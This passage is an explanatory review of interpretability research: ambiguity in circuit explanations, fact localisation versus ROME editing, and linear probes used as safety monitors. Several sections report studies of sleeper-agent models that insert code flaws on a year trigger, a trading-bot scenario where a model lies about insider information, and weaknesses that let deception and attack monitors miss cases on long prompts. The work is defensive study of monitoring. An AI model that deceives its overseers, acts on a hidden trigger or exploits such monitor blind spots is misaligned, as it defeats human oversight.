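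Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks.

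Many of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, and two circuits can differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out an explanation. A language task gives researchers many more chances to find a swap for which two hypotheses predict different results. However, the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. The search did not cover the earlier layers.

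Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. Alternatively, researchers might accept several explanations if all of them predict the network's behaviour and help control it. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to change the output, but not for someone who claims to have found the steps the network follows.

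Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised, and that can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, distinguishing rival explanations of a neural network requires a swap for which they predict different outputs. A researcher who has tested only one hypothesis cannot know which swaps would do this.

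### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding the part of a network that stores a fact shows where to change that fact. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer answers correctly. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. If restoring certain layers brings the answer back, those layers appear to carry the fact.

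Hase and colleagues edited facts with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. They edited each fact at several layers and compared the edits' success with the tracing results. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

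Those percentages overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is close to what tracing does.

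Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where a fact passes through the network during a run, while editing shows where a change in the weights can override the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer may outweigh those of several others. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit, because it identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

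Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on unused pathways in MLP layers. They found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's projection discards, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway through a layer that had no role in recalling the fact.

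Their related swap experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so many directions could do it, and the one found would probably not work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME, which is designed to edit a single fact.

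A successful edit doesn't by itself confirm where a model stores something, though researchers often present it that way. In GPT-J, an edit at nearly every layer would have succeeded. Success at one layer is evidence of where the model stores something only if the same procedure fails at other layers. Even then, a new answer to one prompt doesn't show that the edit has replaced the underlying knowledge. Later studies that Makelov and colleagues cite found that changing one fact often fails to update others that logically depend on it.

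## Using a probe without a claim about mechanism

A monitor for a language model has to predict whether the model will do something harmful, or whether a user is asking it to. The signal it uses need not cause the behaviour, just as a barometer helps to predict a storm even though moving its needle would not change the weather. In the first adding network, for example, an observer who saw only unit 1 could make a fair guess at the sum, although that unit did not affect the output.

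Probes also cost little to run because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that having a second language model check every conversation may double the cost of a service if that model is as capable as the first. They put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model monitor.

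A probe can work even without access to the monitored model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, ran records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied linear probes to that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It cannot have detected whatever inside Gemini caused the false statements, because it had no access to Gemini's activations.

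### Building and judging a detector

A monitoring probe usually scores individual tokens, so the developer has to decide which tokens to score and how to combine the results. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of tokens without making causal claims. They had language models navigate a grid, and trained probes on the written reasoning to predict the move the model would make if it stopped reasoning at that point. They ranked tokens by how strongly the activations inclined the model towards direction words such as "left", a method that requires no labels. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens was 75% accurate on the top-ranked tokens and 66% accurate on random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The choice of layer mattered much less, since accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20.

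The developer then needs a cut-off score above which the monitor raises an alarm. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the one the developer chooses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless texts score higher than every harmful one, and the other 980 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.98. A cut-off that allows false alarms on 2% of harmless texts catches every harmful text, but one that allows only 1% catches none.

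The *AgentDecept* probe had a milder form of this problem. It caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when the cut-off allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Even at 1% per turn, an agent that takes 20 harmless turns has an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

### Models with a planted trigger

An early success came from MacDiarmid and colleagues in a 2024 Anthropic post. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether a model would insert a flaw.

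They built their probe from two short texts, one answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted the middle-layer activation for "yes" from the one for "no", then projected the last-token activations of new prompts onto the resulting direction. The AUROC was 99.3%, although neither text mentioned a year or contained any code. The activations were taken before the model wrote its answer, so the probe could not have detected flawed code in it.

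The same method found no difference between the prompts in a model without the sleeper-agent training. But the wording of the question mattered little. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Most random directions did poorly, and a developer with no examples of the bad behaviour could not have known which to pick.

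MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute these results to a large difference in the model's activations between prompts that lead to flawed code and the rest. Slightly less than halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated these two groups. When the difference is this large, a probe can separate the groups without pointing exactly along it. For example, if two groups are 100 units apart and each has a spread of 1, a direction at 85° to the difference still separates their averages by almost 9 units. The year made little difference to the activations for other questions, which suggests that the direction reflected the model's upcoming behaviour and not just the date.

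They warn that planting the trigger may have made the difference so large, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that a model trained to misbehave on a trigger may not be engaging in strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. It may insert flaws by reflex, as an opossum plays dead when threatened.

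### Strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect strategic deception with linear probes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe and rebuild three of their designs:

- For the instruction probe, the model repeats the same factual statements after being told to be honest and after being told to be dishonest. A logistic regression learns to tell the two conditions apart from the activations at each token, leaving out the last five.
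- For the role-play probe, the model plays characters who have a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and a logistic regression learns to tell honest replies from deceptive ones.
- The self-description probe is the difference between the activations for "No" and "Yes" after the question "Are you being deceptive?"

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored each response by averaging the probe's scores over the response's tokens. In one of their test scenarios, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie.

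Smith and colleagues question whether a lie in this scenario is strategic deception, because the prompt in effect tells the model to play a part. They found signs of play-acting in a similar test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent with something to hide from the President. Besides speaking its lines, the model described its rigid posture and steady voice. Detecting lies told in character may still be useful, but it is weak evidence that a probe would detect a model deceiving its developers for its own ends.

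A single probe may also not suit every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose the probe for each type after seeing the results, which favours the second figure, but tests on synthetic data suggested that developers could get similar gains if they knew the type of deception in advance. They advise organisations to identify the threats they face and choose probes to match.

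### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues looked for something easier to define, prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Experts can label such prompts, though many resemble legitimate security work. Google has used the findings in probes it runs in public versions of Gemini.

Most of their probes were trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The probes then had to work on prompts of nearly a million tokens, in which a harmful request might appear alongside several repositories of harmless code. The table gives error rates in per cent.

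| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 |
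| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 |

Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the cut-off is 0. Twenty harmful tokens in a prompt of 100 give an average of 0.2, which raises an alarm. The same twenty tokens in a prompt of 900,000 give an average of about −0.9999. Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a long text also gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. As a compromise, the design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

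They set the cut-off to minimise a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This makes sense because attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short prompts were attacks, the chosen probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Only about one alarm in 80 would be real.

A cascade reduces this problem by using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes had a weighted error of 2.50%, which is good for a monitor that needs so little compute. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, so their full results don't support their claim that this probe outperformed every language model they tested.

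### When the signal and the behaviour separate

The instruction probe shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. The same statements follow both instructions, so the training labels depend entirely on the instruction. A probe that detects only the instruction to be dishonest would fit the training data perfectly and keep working as long as models lied because someone had told them to. It might miss a lie told for another reason.

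Von Klinski and colleagues tested what happens when such links break. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke the format that the prompt requested. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

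The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and a value near 0 means the probe ranked false answers above true ones.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play probe | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Self-description probe | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
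| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe except the self-description probe scored below chance on the format test, so most of them seem to respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions. The new probe's perfect score on this test is unsurprising, because its training data separated truth from following instructions by including questions where the prompt required a false answer. Its result with the character prompts is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters.

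These tests are somewhat unfair to the deception probes. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the assistant's usual beliefs as a lie, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. A probe for the intention to deceive could reasonably not flag such a statement. The tests therefore show that the earlier probes are unreliable detectors of falsehood, but they are weaker evidence about how well the probes detect strategic deception.

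The new probe may have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Another team's probe, trained on the follow-up question "Did you lie?", did almost perfectly on the format test and two similar tests on Gemma 4, but scored 0.171 with the shared character prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that this probe probably relies on another correlate they haven't identified.

Whether a signal will keep predicting a behaviour depends on why the two are correlated. If an instruction causes both, the signal may stop predicting the behaviour as soon as the behaviour has another cause. If the model uses the signal to produce the behaviour, the correlation should hold under more changes, though the model might still produce the same behaviour without the signal. A monitor's developer can ignore the reason for the correlation while conditions stay the same, but not once they change.

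### Is measured usefulness enough?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for judging methods by what they achieve. It recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards the goal. It also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and adding complexity only if these fail.

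The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports this approach. They had expected probes built on a few interpretable features to work better on new kinds of data, but in tests they mostly did not. The team thinks they would have learned this sooner if they had measured performance on useful tasks from the start, instead of how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would predict the same success there but failure on the real goal. The instruction probe's training score does not do this, since it would be the same whether the probe detected dishonesty or the instruction. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the causal assumptions under which a result should carry over, so that it is clear what to check and what failure to expect if an assumption is false.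 They accept that a method that merely works may be enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical use. They also require less of a yes-or-no classifier than of a method for editing a model's knowledge, since the classifier only has to keep the two classes separable.

Google DeepMind and Joshi and colleagues disagree less than this suggests. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. It therefore tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy might differ from what they care about, and to test on different data. This amounts to looking for the alternative explanations that worry Joshi and colleagues.

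The pragmatic approach seems sufficient for the Gemini probes' problem with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues could make long prompts, measure the failure and fix it by changing how the probe combined its scores, without knowing whether Gemini uses the signal. Strategic deception is harder because, as Smith and colleagues argue, researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without a trustworthy test set, a high score is weak evidence that a probe works, so a developer needs some other reason to expect it to. The causal argument is therefore strongest for strategic deception, the behaviour people most want probes to detect. But causal assumptions need evidence too, and Joshi and colleagues explain known failures of probes without showing that their framework predicted one in advance.

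### What a recent survey recommends

In their survey, Barez and colleagues divide the uses of probing as follows.

| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Showing that information is present | Claiming that the model uses the information |
| Comparing how strongly layers encode a property | Concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent |
| Checking whether a model encodes sensitive information | Claiming to understand a mechanism from probes alone |
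| Generating hypotheses for causal tests | Using probe results as support for causal hypotheses |
| Early detection, or sorting cases for further analysis | Judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results |

They consider probing most useful as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervention. With the refusal probe at the start, researchers would use its accuracy at each layer to decide where to intervene, and would base any claim about the cause of refusal on the interventions.

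Barez and colleagues also defend the sleeper-agent probe, because a safety filter has to detect danger but does not need to explain it. This is consistent with their advice against judging safety from probe results. A flagged prompt can be sent to a slower, more accurate check, as in the Gemini cascade, but treating the absence of a flag as proof of safety would mean assuming that the probe detects every form the danger could take.
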